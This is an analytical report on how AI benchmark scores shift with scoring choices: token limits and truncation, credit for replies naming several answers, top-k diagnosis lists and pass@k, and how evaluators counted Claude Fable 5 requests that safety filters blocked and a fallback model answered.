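Counting cut-off replies as wrong avoids this bias, but the score then depends on the length limit as well as the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K repeatedly, changing only the limit.

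| Limit, in tokens | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The first score corresponds to one right answer out of 1,319, which is so low that nobody would publish it as a measure of mathematical ability. A score of 51.55% looks plausible, so a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the length limit had affected it.

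Whether a limit is too low depends on how much the model writes. In Nie and colleagues' test, the same model answering the same questions directly scored 87.5% with a limit of 256 tokens, 36 points higher than in Verma's test. Its replies were evidently shorter in Nie and colleagues' test, since 89% finished, compared with 41% in Verma's.

A tight limit can also make a better model score worse. Qwen3.5-27B is larger and newer than Qwen3-8B and was more accurate when answering directly, at 95.5%. When it reasoned with a limit of 512 tokens, only 0.7% of its replies finished, and its accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 56.9% for the smaller model. Nie and colleagues conclude that the harm from a limit grows with model size. But in their own figures, Qwen3.5-9B, from the same generation as the 27B model, lost just as much accuracy, so the newer generation's longer reasoning may matter more than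 size.

### Reasoning models with generous limits

Raising the limit mostly solves the problem on easy questions but not on hard ones. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, 64 times as many as in the 512-token test. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies hit the limit on MATH-500, but up to 11.4% did on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

The table shows the four reasoning runs on AIME. The last column is calculated from the other published figures and leaves out replies in which the grader found no answer.

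| Model | Replies cut off | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 10.3% | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.9% | 76.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 72.2% | 78.3% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 11.4% | 70.8% | 77.9% |

Changing the rule moves each score by 5 to 7 points but doesn't change the order of the models. That shift is larger than some of the gaps between models, so comparing a score from one column with a score from the other could easily put the wrong model first.

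The runs without reasoning hit the limit less often on AIME, between 0.3% and 6.8% of the time. But when Althoubi ran the two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on five benchmarks, the limit cut off more replies without reasoning in seven of the ten comparisons.

This is surprising, because replies without reasoning are usually far shorter. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B without reasoning averaged about 1,900 tokens, but 2.3% of its replies reached 32,768 tokens. In many of these, the model was probably stuck repeating itself. If so, a higher limit would not have helped, and counting the replies as wrong is fair.

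An average truncation rate can understate how much truncation lowers accuracy at particular problem sizes. In a test by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5 had to add two numbers of up to 128 binary digits and get every digit of the sum right. Between 3% and 25% of replies ran out of tokens, depending on how the prompt arranged the digits, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some sizes.

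A truncation rate of at most 25% across all sizes can change the score at one size by 58 points because truncation was most common at intermediate sizes. Overall accuracy is coverage (F, the share of replies that finished) times the accuracy of finished replies (a), so the two rules differ by (1 − F) × a. That difference can't exceed 1 − F, the share of replies cut off, so at least 58% of replies at the worst size must have hit the limit. This uneven truncation is also why GPT-5 did worse on some medium-sized sums than on larger ones in three of the four arrangements.

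Despite this, the choice of rule changed none of the final grades. Altabaa and colleagues called a task easy for a model if the model scored at least 90% at the largest size, and hard otherwise, so a large change in accuracy at a medium size didn't affect the grade. Their conclusions hold, but a plot of accuracy against size based on the same results would be misleading.

### Does the limit stand for a real cost?

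Evaluators can defend a length limit because users face one too, since someone has to pay for the computing time each token takes. Averaged over Althoubi's benchmarks, the two Qwen3 models wrote 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. Nie and colleagues point out that raising the limit until every reply finishes could multiply the cost and the waiting time. If a company can afford only 512 tokens per answer, 56.9% is the right figure for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, and the company should switch reasoning off.

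The defence works if the evaluator uses the limit that users will face. It doesn't cover SecEval's five-token limit, which came from an assumption about what an answer looks like. It is also weaker if the model isn't told the limit, because a model told it had 512 tokens might reason more briefly. A system can also be designed to give an answer even when its reasoning is cut off. In a method tested by Nie and colleagues, the model first tries to answer directly. If that attempt doesn't finish, the model reasons, and the reasoning, finished or not, goes to a separate step that has its own token allowance for the answer. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, this method scored 74.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared 4,096 tokens.

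Comparisons between models need to use the same length limit for every model, or at least state each model's limit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason more briefly, and report that the trained models can outperform Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at matched reasoning lengths. On AIME, Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10%. Two other large models, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and scored 0%, which suggests that all their replies hit a 2,048-token limit.

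The small models had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The most concise version of the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1,945 tokens on AIME, so the average lengths match, but a 5,000-token reply could count for the small model and apparently not for Gemini. In Althoubi's tests, reasoning models averaged 14,500 to 18,000 tokens on AIME. A score of 10% with about 2,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of how good Gemini is at mathematics.

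Verma recommends raising the limit on a trial set of questions until almost every reply finishes and the score stops rising. The evaluator should then publish the limit, the typical reply length and the share of replies that hit the limit. This seems right for testing what a model can do, but an evaluator testing what it can do at a given price should keep the limit and count unfinished replies as wrong.

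### Deducting points for length

A length limit is a crude way to account for the resources a reply uses. Under a 512-token limit, correct replies of 100 and 500 tokens get the same score, while a reply that needs 513 gets zero. An evaluation could instead let every reply finish and deduct points according to its length.

Zeng and colleagues do this in training, though not in their evaluation, where they report accuracy and average length side by side. When a right reply of T tokens exceeds a target length L, the training reduces the credit for the less useful parts of its reasoning in proportion to

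(T − L)/T

A reply twice as long as the target has a value of 0.5, and one four times as long has a value of 0.75. The method uses the model's confidence in each word to identify the useful parts of a reply, and gives those parts extra credit. The target gets shorter during training.

This training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average reply from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. Two of the other four models each lost about 4 points of accuracy. Some of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain may have come from finishing more of its replies within the limit of 8,192 tokens. Before the training, it averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its replies must have hit the limit.

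The training rule would need changing before anyone used it to score an evaluation. It deducts nothing for wrong replies, however long, because its purpose is to teach the model which parts of a successful solution to keep. A user pays for the tokens in a wrong reply as well. A simple score that charges for both is

**score = accuracy − c × (average tokens/1,000)**

where accuracy is in percentage points and c is the number of points deducted per 1,000 tokens. The table applies it to Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B, and shows the value of c at which reasoning stops being worthwhile.

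| Benchmark | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Extra tokens per question | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 52.8 points | 11,053 | 4.8 |
| MATH-500 | 11.3 points | 4,051 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.8 points | 3,760 | 2.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12.7 points | 7,536 | 1.7 |

With a deduction of 2.5 points per 1,000 tokens, the model scores higher with reasoning on the two mathematics benchmarks and higher without it on the other two. The right deduction depends on what a correct answer is worth. If 1,000 tokens cost one cent and a correct answer is worth a dollar, the deduction is 1 point, and reasoning raises the score on all four benchmarks. If a correct answer is worth only 20 cents, the deduction is 5 points, and reasoning raises the score on none of them.

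## Replies that name several answers: from exam papers to model grading

Some replies finish within the length limit but name more than one answer, such as "ANSWER: −34 or −101" for the boiling point of chlorine. The evaluator must decide how much credit to give them. Examiners have long faced the same problem, because students can often narrow a multiple-choice question down to two or three options but not to one. Tests that let students select several options date back to work by Dressel and Schmid in 1953, according to Otoyo and Bush's *Addressing the shortcomings of traditional multiple-choice tests*.

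### Five rules, one question

Suppose a question has four options, one of them right, and a candidate gives them a 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% chance of being right. The candidate can name only the most likely option or add others in order of likelihood. If these probabilities are accurate, the average scores are as follows.

| Rule | Names one | Names two | Names three | Names four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
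| Full credit if the right answer is on the list | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| No credit if any named answer is wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit only for the exact set of right answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit divided by the number named | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Elimination scoring (maximum 3 points) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under elimination scoring, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer described in 1956, the candidate crosses out options instead of choosing them. Each wrong option crossed out earns 1 point, and crossing out the right answer loses 3. Here, a candidate who would name two options crosses out the other two. There is an 80% chance that both crossed-out options are wrong, which earns 2 points, and a 20% chance that one of them is right, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 points. The average score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

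A candidate with the same knowledge does best by listing four options if the right answer only needs to be on the list, two under elimination scoring, and one under the other three rules. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) compared six scoring methods and also found that the same partial knowledge earns substantially different scores under different methods.

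### Where the best list ends

If a reply gets full credit whenever it includes the right answer, each extra option raises the average score by that option's chance of being right. If credit is divided by the number of options named, the average score is the mean of their chances of being right, which can't exceed the highest of those chances. Adding a second option to the most likely one therefore never raises the average score, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are equally likely.

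Elimination scoring falls in between. Let n be the number of options, k the number named, and P the chance that the right answer is among them. The candidate earns n − k points if it is and loses k points if it isn't, so the average is

P(n − k) − (1 − P)k = **nP − k**

Since P is the sum of the chances of the named options, an option with chance p adds np − 1 to the total. It is worth naming only if p is greater than 1/n, which is 25% with four options, so the candidate should keep the options at 50% and 30% and cross out the other two. A marking scheme that awards 3 points for selecting the right option and deducts 1 for each wrong one gives the same totals.

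If the penalty for crossing out the right answer is too small, candidates can gain points on average by guessing. *More "Oust The Incorrect"*, a note on test design, examines a version in which a candidate who crosses out the right answer scores zero on the question instead of losing points. Someone who knows nothing can then cross out two of the four options at random, earn 2 points half the time, and average 1 point out of 3. With the 3-point penalty, random crossing out averages zero, however many options the candidate removes.

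Even from the best list, a grader can tell little about how sure the candidate is. Under elimination scoring, a candidate who is 60% sure of an option would name it alone, and so would a candidate who is 99% sure, provided that no other option is above 25%. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived the best strategy under several scoring systems. They concluded that only a system in which candidates state their probabilities, and score best by stating them honestly, separates guessing from knowledge satisfactorily. They also argued that leaving out the printed options doesn't prevent guessing. A student who can think of two possible answers to an open question in effect faces a multiple-choice question with two options, and the same is presumably true of a language model.

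### What students do with the choice

Otoyo and Bush tried divided credit with 75 computing students, who answered every question twice, once with a single choice and once with as many options as they liked. Of the 200 test papers analysed, 101 scored higher with single choices and 52 scored higher with lists. Listing options should lower scores slightly, because a student who leans towards one option but adds a second for safety loses half a point whenever the first was right. Even so, 44% of the students who answered a questionnaire found the list format less stressful, while 24% found the single-choice format less stressful.

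A larger trial used a variant of elimination scoring devised by Arnold and Arnold. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, compared it with ordinary deductions for wrong answers in real examinations taken by 683 medical students. Crossing out the right answer always costs 1/(n − 1), and a list of k options that includes it earns

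**(n − k) / (k(n − 1))**

The formula above is divided credit with a correction for guessing. It takes the divided credit 1/k, subtracts the 1/n that a blind guesser would average, and divides by 1 − 1/n so that the maximum is 1 again. Because every reply is rescaled in the same way, the best list still has one option. In the worked example, naming one, two, three or four options earns an average of 0.33, 0.20, 0.09 or 0.

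The medical students nevertheless named several options on 15% to 19% of questions, on average. They left fewer questions blank than with ordinary deductions, and their average scores did not differ significantly once the analysis allowed for ability, gender and examination date. A student torn equally between two options gets the same average score from naming both as from guessing, but with less risk, which appeals to risk-averse people. A model trained to maximise its average score would have no reason to name several options, so an evaluator who wants models to reveal their second choices would do better with ordinary elimination scoring, which gives marks for them.

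Decades of experiments on students haven't identified a clearly best way to score partial knowledge. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that the results depended on the subject being tested and that no method was always best.

### One letter where the key has two

The "no wrong answers" and "exact set" rules give the same score when a question has one right answer, but can differ when it has several, as 927 of the 2,189 questions in the cybersecurity test SecEval do. SecEval gives credit only for the exact set. Berriche and colleagues found that the eight models with readable output each answered between 10.1% and 33.0% of these 927 questions with a single letter, and SecEval gave no credit for those replies.

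The instructions were partly at fault, because SecEval's general prompt asks for "the correct answers" but the wording of individual questions can suggest that there is only one. For example, one question asks which controls would secure communication between a mobile application and its servers. The correct answers are A and D, but Gemma-4 replied "D: Ensuring backend services".

| Rule | Credit for D when the key is A and D |
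|---|---|
| At least one right answer named | 1 |
| No wrong answer named | 1 |
| Each of the four options marked separately | 0.75 |
| F1, a measure of overlap between two sets | 0.67 |
| Exact set | 0 |

F1 is twice the number of right answers named, divided by the total number of answers named plus the number in the key, or 2 × 1/(1 + 2) here. AthenaBench, another of the audited benchmarks, uses F1 for one of its tasks. Marking each option separately is generous because the model also gets credit for not naming B and C, so even a blank reply would earn 0.5.

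The exact-set rule makes sense if a partial answer is useless, as it might be when an attacker needs only one unprotected route. But the rule needs a reliable key. On another SecEval question, about web addresses that carry sensitive data, the key lists A and D, while most models named all four options. An automated check against authoritative sources found that the key had left out at least one valid answer. Under an exact-set rule, such an omission means that every complete reply is marked wrong.

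Single-letter replies explain only part of the low scores. Gemma-4 gave the most of any model, 306, or 14.0% of all SecEval questions. Full credit for every one would have raised its score from 9.5% to at most 23.5%, far below the 78.3% it scored under the auditors' standardised pipeline. SecEval's five-token limit may also have caused some of the single-letter replies. "D: Ensuring backend services" is about five tokens long, so the reply may have been cut off before the model could name A.

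### Guesses in running text

When a question has no lettered options, the grader has to decide which of the answers in a reply to treat as the model's answer. SimpleQA's grader, which allows hedging but fails any reply that contradicts the reference answer, would fail "Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk" on the World Cup question. As under the exact-set rule, a model choosing between two names should therefore give only the likelier one.

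Other graders look for the answer the model settled on. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 is instructed to take the "most prominent/final selection" when a reply contains inconsistent answers. Asked about the root cause of a software flaw, Llama-3.3 first correctly called the flaw a classic example of CWE-79, then proposed and rejected other codes in a loop and never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 recorded no answer and marked the reply incorrect. A program that searched for CWE-79 anywhere in the reply would have marked it correct, while CTI-Bench's own script takes the last code in the reply, regardless of what the model said about it.

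GPT-5.4 found no settled answer in 1,733 of its 486,620 grading decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded those replies again, it agreed in 94.6% of cases. Human annotators found seven errors among the difficult cases. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave credit for an answer the model hadn't committed to, and sometimes missed one that the model had committed to. Errors of the first kind reward models for mentioning many candidate answers, but they seem to be rare.

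Graders can score the same reply differently if their instructions differ. Molfese and colleagues told their annotators to classify a reply as having no valid answer if its reasoning supported C but it ended with "Answer: A". A grader told to take the final selection would record A, and if A is correct, the model would get a point that it wouldn't get under the first rule. The first rule is stricter about lucky answers, since the model's reasoning supported a different option, but most users would act on the last line.

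### Lists of diagnoses

In medicine, a list is often what the user wants. A doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and then orders tests to narrow it down. Evaluators usually score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k. This is the "on the list" rule with a limit on length, which stops a model from getting credit by naming every disease. *H-DDx* (2025), for example, asked 22 models for five diagnoses per patient and checked whether the true one was among them.

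Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, report both figures for CaBot, so their results show how much the list adds. CaBot searches the medical literature and writes a discussion of a case. The team ran it with GPT-5.4 on referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illness previous doctors could not identify.

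| Cases | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis named anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 35 (48.6%) | 46 (63.9%) |
| 26 with a diagnosis from the network's evaluation | 12 (46.2%) | 13 (50.0%) |
| 46 with only a suggested diagnosis | 21 (45.7%) | 33 (71.7%) |

(The first-place counts for the two groups add up to 33, not 35. The total apparently includes two cases in which CaBot's first choice matched only the broad category of the disease.)

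Scoring CaBot's whole discussion instead of only its first choice adds 15 percentage points overall. Nearly all of the gain comes from patients for whom the diagnosis counted as right was itself a hypothesis based on a review of their records. Where the network had reached a diagnosis through its own evaluation, the list added one case in 26. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that the longer list mainly helped CaBot include the specialists' leading guess, which may be wrong.

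The paper's abstract gives a third figure, that CaBot identified the working diagnosis in 50 of the 72 cases (69%). According to the results section, those are the cases in which it named the right broad category. A reader of the abstract alone could easily mistake 69% for the success rate on specific diagnoses, but CaBot put the right one first in fewer than half the cases. Some referral letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a set of 26 cases whose letters didn't, CaBot put it first in six and named it at any position in eight.

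CaBot writes an essay, so the number of diagnoses it can mention isn't fixed, and its 63.9% isn't comparable with a top-five score. *RareLens* (2026) reports that its system had the right rare disease in its top five in 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% at a follow-up visit, when test results were available. Even with scores this high, a doctor would still have to find the right disease among the five, so *RareLens* also uses a score that depends on the order of the list. In the standard version of this measure, a single right answer in position r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth. This rewards putting the best guess first, but adding another diagnosis at the end never lowers the score.

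Longer lists also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. In *H-DDx*, the grader judges, yes or no, whether a predicted diagnosis matches the true one. If a grader wrongly accepted 2% of wrong diagnoses, independently of one another, a list of five wrong ones would pass 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵).

Patients can have more than one disease, so a diagnosis question, like some questions in SecEval, can have several correct answers. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives full credit for naming any one of the true diagnoses, where SecEval would give none. A more lenient score also accepts other plausible diagnoses, but at stages where the model can order investigations, the model must have ordered at least one that supports the diagnosis. This requirement makes it harder for a model to score by reciting common diseases.

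The simplest safeguard is to record the position of the right answer in the list. The grading instructions in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) require this for every reply, from first place to fifth or "none", so anyone can calculate the score for each length of list from the same data. They also rule out diagnoses that are too broad, such as "uveitis" (inflammation inside the eye) for a specific form of it, because one such entry would cover many possible answers. On examinations with fixed options, top-k scores should also be compared with chance. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's two highest-ranked options included the right one on 85.25% of questions from an endocrinology examination. On a question with four options, two random picks would include the right one half the time.

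### Several answers and several attempts

A list of answers in one reply is different from several separate replies to the same question. Evaluators of programming ability often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model with p = 0.3 has a 30% chance with one attempt and an 83% chance with five.

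A model can make every entry in a list different, but separate attempts may repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model assigns the four options the probabilities from the worked example, and in each attempt picks an option with the probability it assigned to that option. Two attempts would include the right answer about 57% of the time, compared with 80% for a list of the two most likely options. Four attempts would include it about 78% of the time, while a list of all four options always would.

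Pass@k also depends on how a model's successes are spread over the questions. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest averages 50% with one attempt, and so does a model with a 50% chance on every problem. With five attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 97%. An evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each question and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula would give 97% for both models.

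The higher figure matters in practice only if the user can recognise a right answer. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run five versions of a program and keep one that passes, so pass@5 measures how often that programmer would get a working program. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a drug dose usually gets one reply and can't tell whether it is right, so single-attempt accuracy is the relevant figure for them.

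## Requests blocked by a safety filter: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety filters that block some requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another Claude model, called the fallback, can answer a blocked request instead, and evaluators have to decide whether to count that answer. The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8% on one benchmark, depending on that decision.

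### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is on general sale with safety filters, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of those filters removed and is available only to a small group of approved organisations. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the filters are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. A block therefore differs from an ordinary refusal, in which the model itself declines.

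Anthropic set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. It acknowledges that they also catch harmless requests. At launch the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, the web, desktop and phone apps automatically pass a blocked request to Opus and tell the user. Through the programming interface (API), which most evaluators use, a blocked request gets no answer unless the developer has switched on a fallback.

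When a request is blocked and no fallback model is set, the API returns a normal response with empty content. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A scoring program that looks only at the text will mark the blank answer wrong. *Fallbacks*, part of UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error instead. Inspect also records which model produced each reply.

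Several details of the fallback system can affect a score:

- A filter can step in after the model has started to answer. If the API is sending the reply piece by piece, the fallback continues from the text so far. Otherwise it starts again without seeing that text.
- After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour. In a task with many steps, one block can hand over all the remaining work.
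- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal. An evaluator who sends too many requests at once could therefore get a lower score for reasons unrelated to either model's ability.

### Three scores from one run

Let b be the share of tasks that the filters block, u the success rate of the named model on the other tasks, and v the success rate on the blocked tasks once the fallback takes over. Then

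**score with blocked tasks counted as wrong = (1 − b)u**

**score with blocked tasks left out = u**

**score with the fallback credited = (1 − b)u + bv**

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law, finance and programming, published enough figures to calculate all three for Fable 5.1. It ran the model in September 2026 with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.90% if successes on those tasks count and 10.69% if all of those tasks are treated as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so 32 of the successes involved a fallback.

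The table also shows Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. There, only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback.

| Rule | What the score describes | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked counted as wrong | The filtered model alone, as sold through the API with no fallback | 28/262 = 10.7% | 211/267 = 79.0% |
| Fallback credited | The product with its fallback, as in Anthropic's apps | 60/262 = 22.9% | 227/267 = 85.0% |
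| Blocked left out | The underlying model, but only on tasks that the filters allow | 28/67 = 41.8% | 211/244 = 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the highest score is almost four times the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, the range is 7.5 points, which is still large enough to matter when comparing leading models with similar scores.

None of these scores measures what the underlying model could do on the whole benchmark. Without filters, Fable 5.1 might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 195 affected SRE Bench tasks, so its score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. The 41.8% on the other 67 tasks may not be a good estimate for the full set, because the success rate on the affected tasks was only 16.4%. Those tasks may have been harder, or the fallback models may be weaker. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help to separate the two explanations. If it did much worse on the 195 than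 on the other 67, the affected tasks were probably harder, and 41.8% is probably too high for the full set.

### What the evaluators chose

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 at launch with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The combined system scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time. Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

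Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, one part of the index, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. On this test, 9% of the questions went to the fallback. If every blocked question counted as wrong, Fable 5 would score between 44% and 53%. That score would be about 49% if Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked questions as on the whole test. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would then shrink by more than half.

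The share of blocked tasks depends heavily on the subject. Filters blocked only 2% of the office and professional tasks in GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reports that the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of users' sessions on average, so benchmarks with many science or security questions make blocks look more common than they are in everyday use.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) again credited the fallback, but reported that the fallback produced about 4% of output tokens across the index. The earlier figure was a share of tasks, so the lower number doesn't show that the filters blocked half as many tasks. A science question may need far fewer tokens than a long programming task, so if most blocked requests are science questions, their share of tokens will be smaller than their share of tasks.

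Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with a fallback in June, after getting "a high rate of refusals" on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU (a test with images) as the benchmarks most affected. The company also published a second set of scores, in which every refusal counted as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, compares the two sets. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

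These two figures also imply that Fable 5 answered between 89% and 100% of the unblocked questions correctly. Crediting the fallback added 37.6 points, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself, so the filters can't have blocked more than 44.4%. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test without the filters. The 55.56% therefore fairly describes what a developer without a fallback would receive, but it is a very poor guide to how much science the model knows.

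Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, published separate results for tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. The evaluators ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of some tasks and recorded the change only in a separate log. The Batch's article gives the pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 without a fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% |
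| All tasks, with the fallback credited | 22.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5 has a different score in each row, apparently because the evaluators compared both models on the same tasks. This is better than leaving out blocked tasks for Fable 5 alone, which would compare the two models on different sets of tasks. On the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%.

The article also gives the share of refused tasks as about 35%, which doesn't fit the other numbers. With that share, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or 21.0%. The published rate of 22.0% would require a share of about 15%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and fallbacks differently.

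A small benchmark may not give a useful score whether the evaluator counts blocked tasks as wrong or leaves them out. Suppose the filters blocked nine of 12 tasks. If the evaluator gave those nine a zero, the model could score at most 25%. Leaving them out would avoid penalising the model for the filters, but three tasks would be too few for a meaningful score.

Some evaluators may have unintentionally credited Fable 5 with the fallback model's work. Endor Labs used Claude Code to test whether Fable 5 could repair security flaws without breaking the software. It reported that 59.8% of the repairs passed the functional tests and 19.0% passed the security tests. Claude Code automatically sends blocked requests to Opus, so Opus 4.8 may have written some of the repairs, but one would need the logs to tell how many.

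The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5. It objected to a different safeguard, the requirement that Anthropic keep all prompts and replies for 30 days, because this would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

### What Anthropic's figures describe

Anthropic's System Card reports some results for Mythos 5, some for Fable 5 and some for both. The Fable 5 scores include answers from Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 scores are therefore not a reliable measure of what the public version can do on subjects that the filters cover.

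In ordinary programming the choice makes little difference. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to repair real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap was larger:

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the filters | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% |

If both models had performed at their average rates, the combination would have scored 0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7%, or 86.9%. The actual result was 2.6 points lower. The blocked tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have performed worse when continuing work another model had begun. A gap of this size could also be due to chance.

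Anthropic does not report the score Fable 5 would get if fallbacks counted as failures. That score must be at least 63.4%, the result if Opus 4.8 succeeded in every trial it took over. It would be about 67% if Opus 4.8 succeeded at its usual rate. Fable 5 with its fallback therefore scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8, but it would score far lower than Opus 4.8 without the fallback.

Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The filters classify that as a cybersecurity task and block it. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many working sessions it was allowed, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%.

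A chart in The Batch's article gives Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, yet BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the model ranked first. If Fable 5 contributed nothing, its credited score reflects only the fallback's work. Counting the blocked tasks as wrong would make the score zero, and leaving them out would make it undefined (0/0).

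### Arguments for each rule

One reason to count a blocked task as wrong is that a developer who has not switched on a fallback gets no answer, and Anthropic charges for requests blocked in the biology category even if the model has produced no output. Counting blocked tasks as wrong also ensures that a model gets credit only for its own work. Otherwise a company could report an older model's answers under a new model's name, as seems to have happened by accident on ProgramBench.

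But developers can switch on the fallback with one setting, and most who need an answer presumably would. For them, 55.56% on GPQA Diamond greatly understates the quality of the service. The score also depends on how cautiously Anthropic has set the filters, which it can change without retraining the model.

A score that credits the fallback model's answers reflects what people get in Anthropic's apps, where the handover is automatic, but it is less suitable for comparing models. On SRE Bench, for example, a fallback was involved in about three quarters of Fable 5.1's tasks. Comparing its credited score with Opus 5's would therefore mostly compare Opus models with each other and hide much of any real difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

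Counting the fallback model's answers toward Fable 5's score may also be unfair to other companies. Artificial Analysis notes in its methodology that a model's score may fall if every available API blocks a question, although it considers the effect too small to matter. A model without a fallback loses those points, while Fable 5 can still earn them when a different model answers. Anthropic built the fallback into its product, and other companies are free to do the same. That is a good reason to count the fallback's answers if the leaderboard ranks products, but not if it ranks models.

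Leaving out blocked tasks comes closest to measuring the underlying model. But the filters block tasks by subject, so the remaining set contains little biology, chemistry or security. A biologist would learn almost nothing from the results about how useful Fable 5 would be at work. Using the same reduced set for every model, as Agents' Last Exam apparently did, makes the comparison fair but still leaves those subjects mostly untested.

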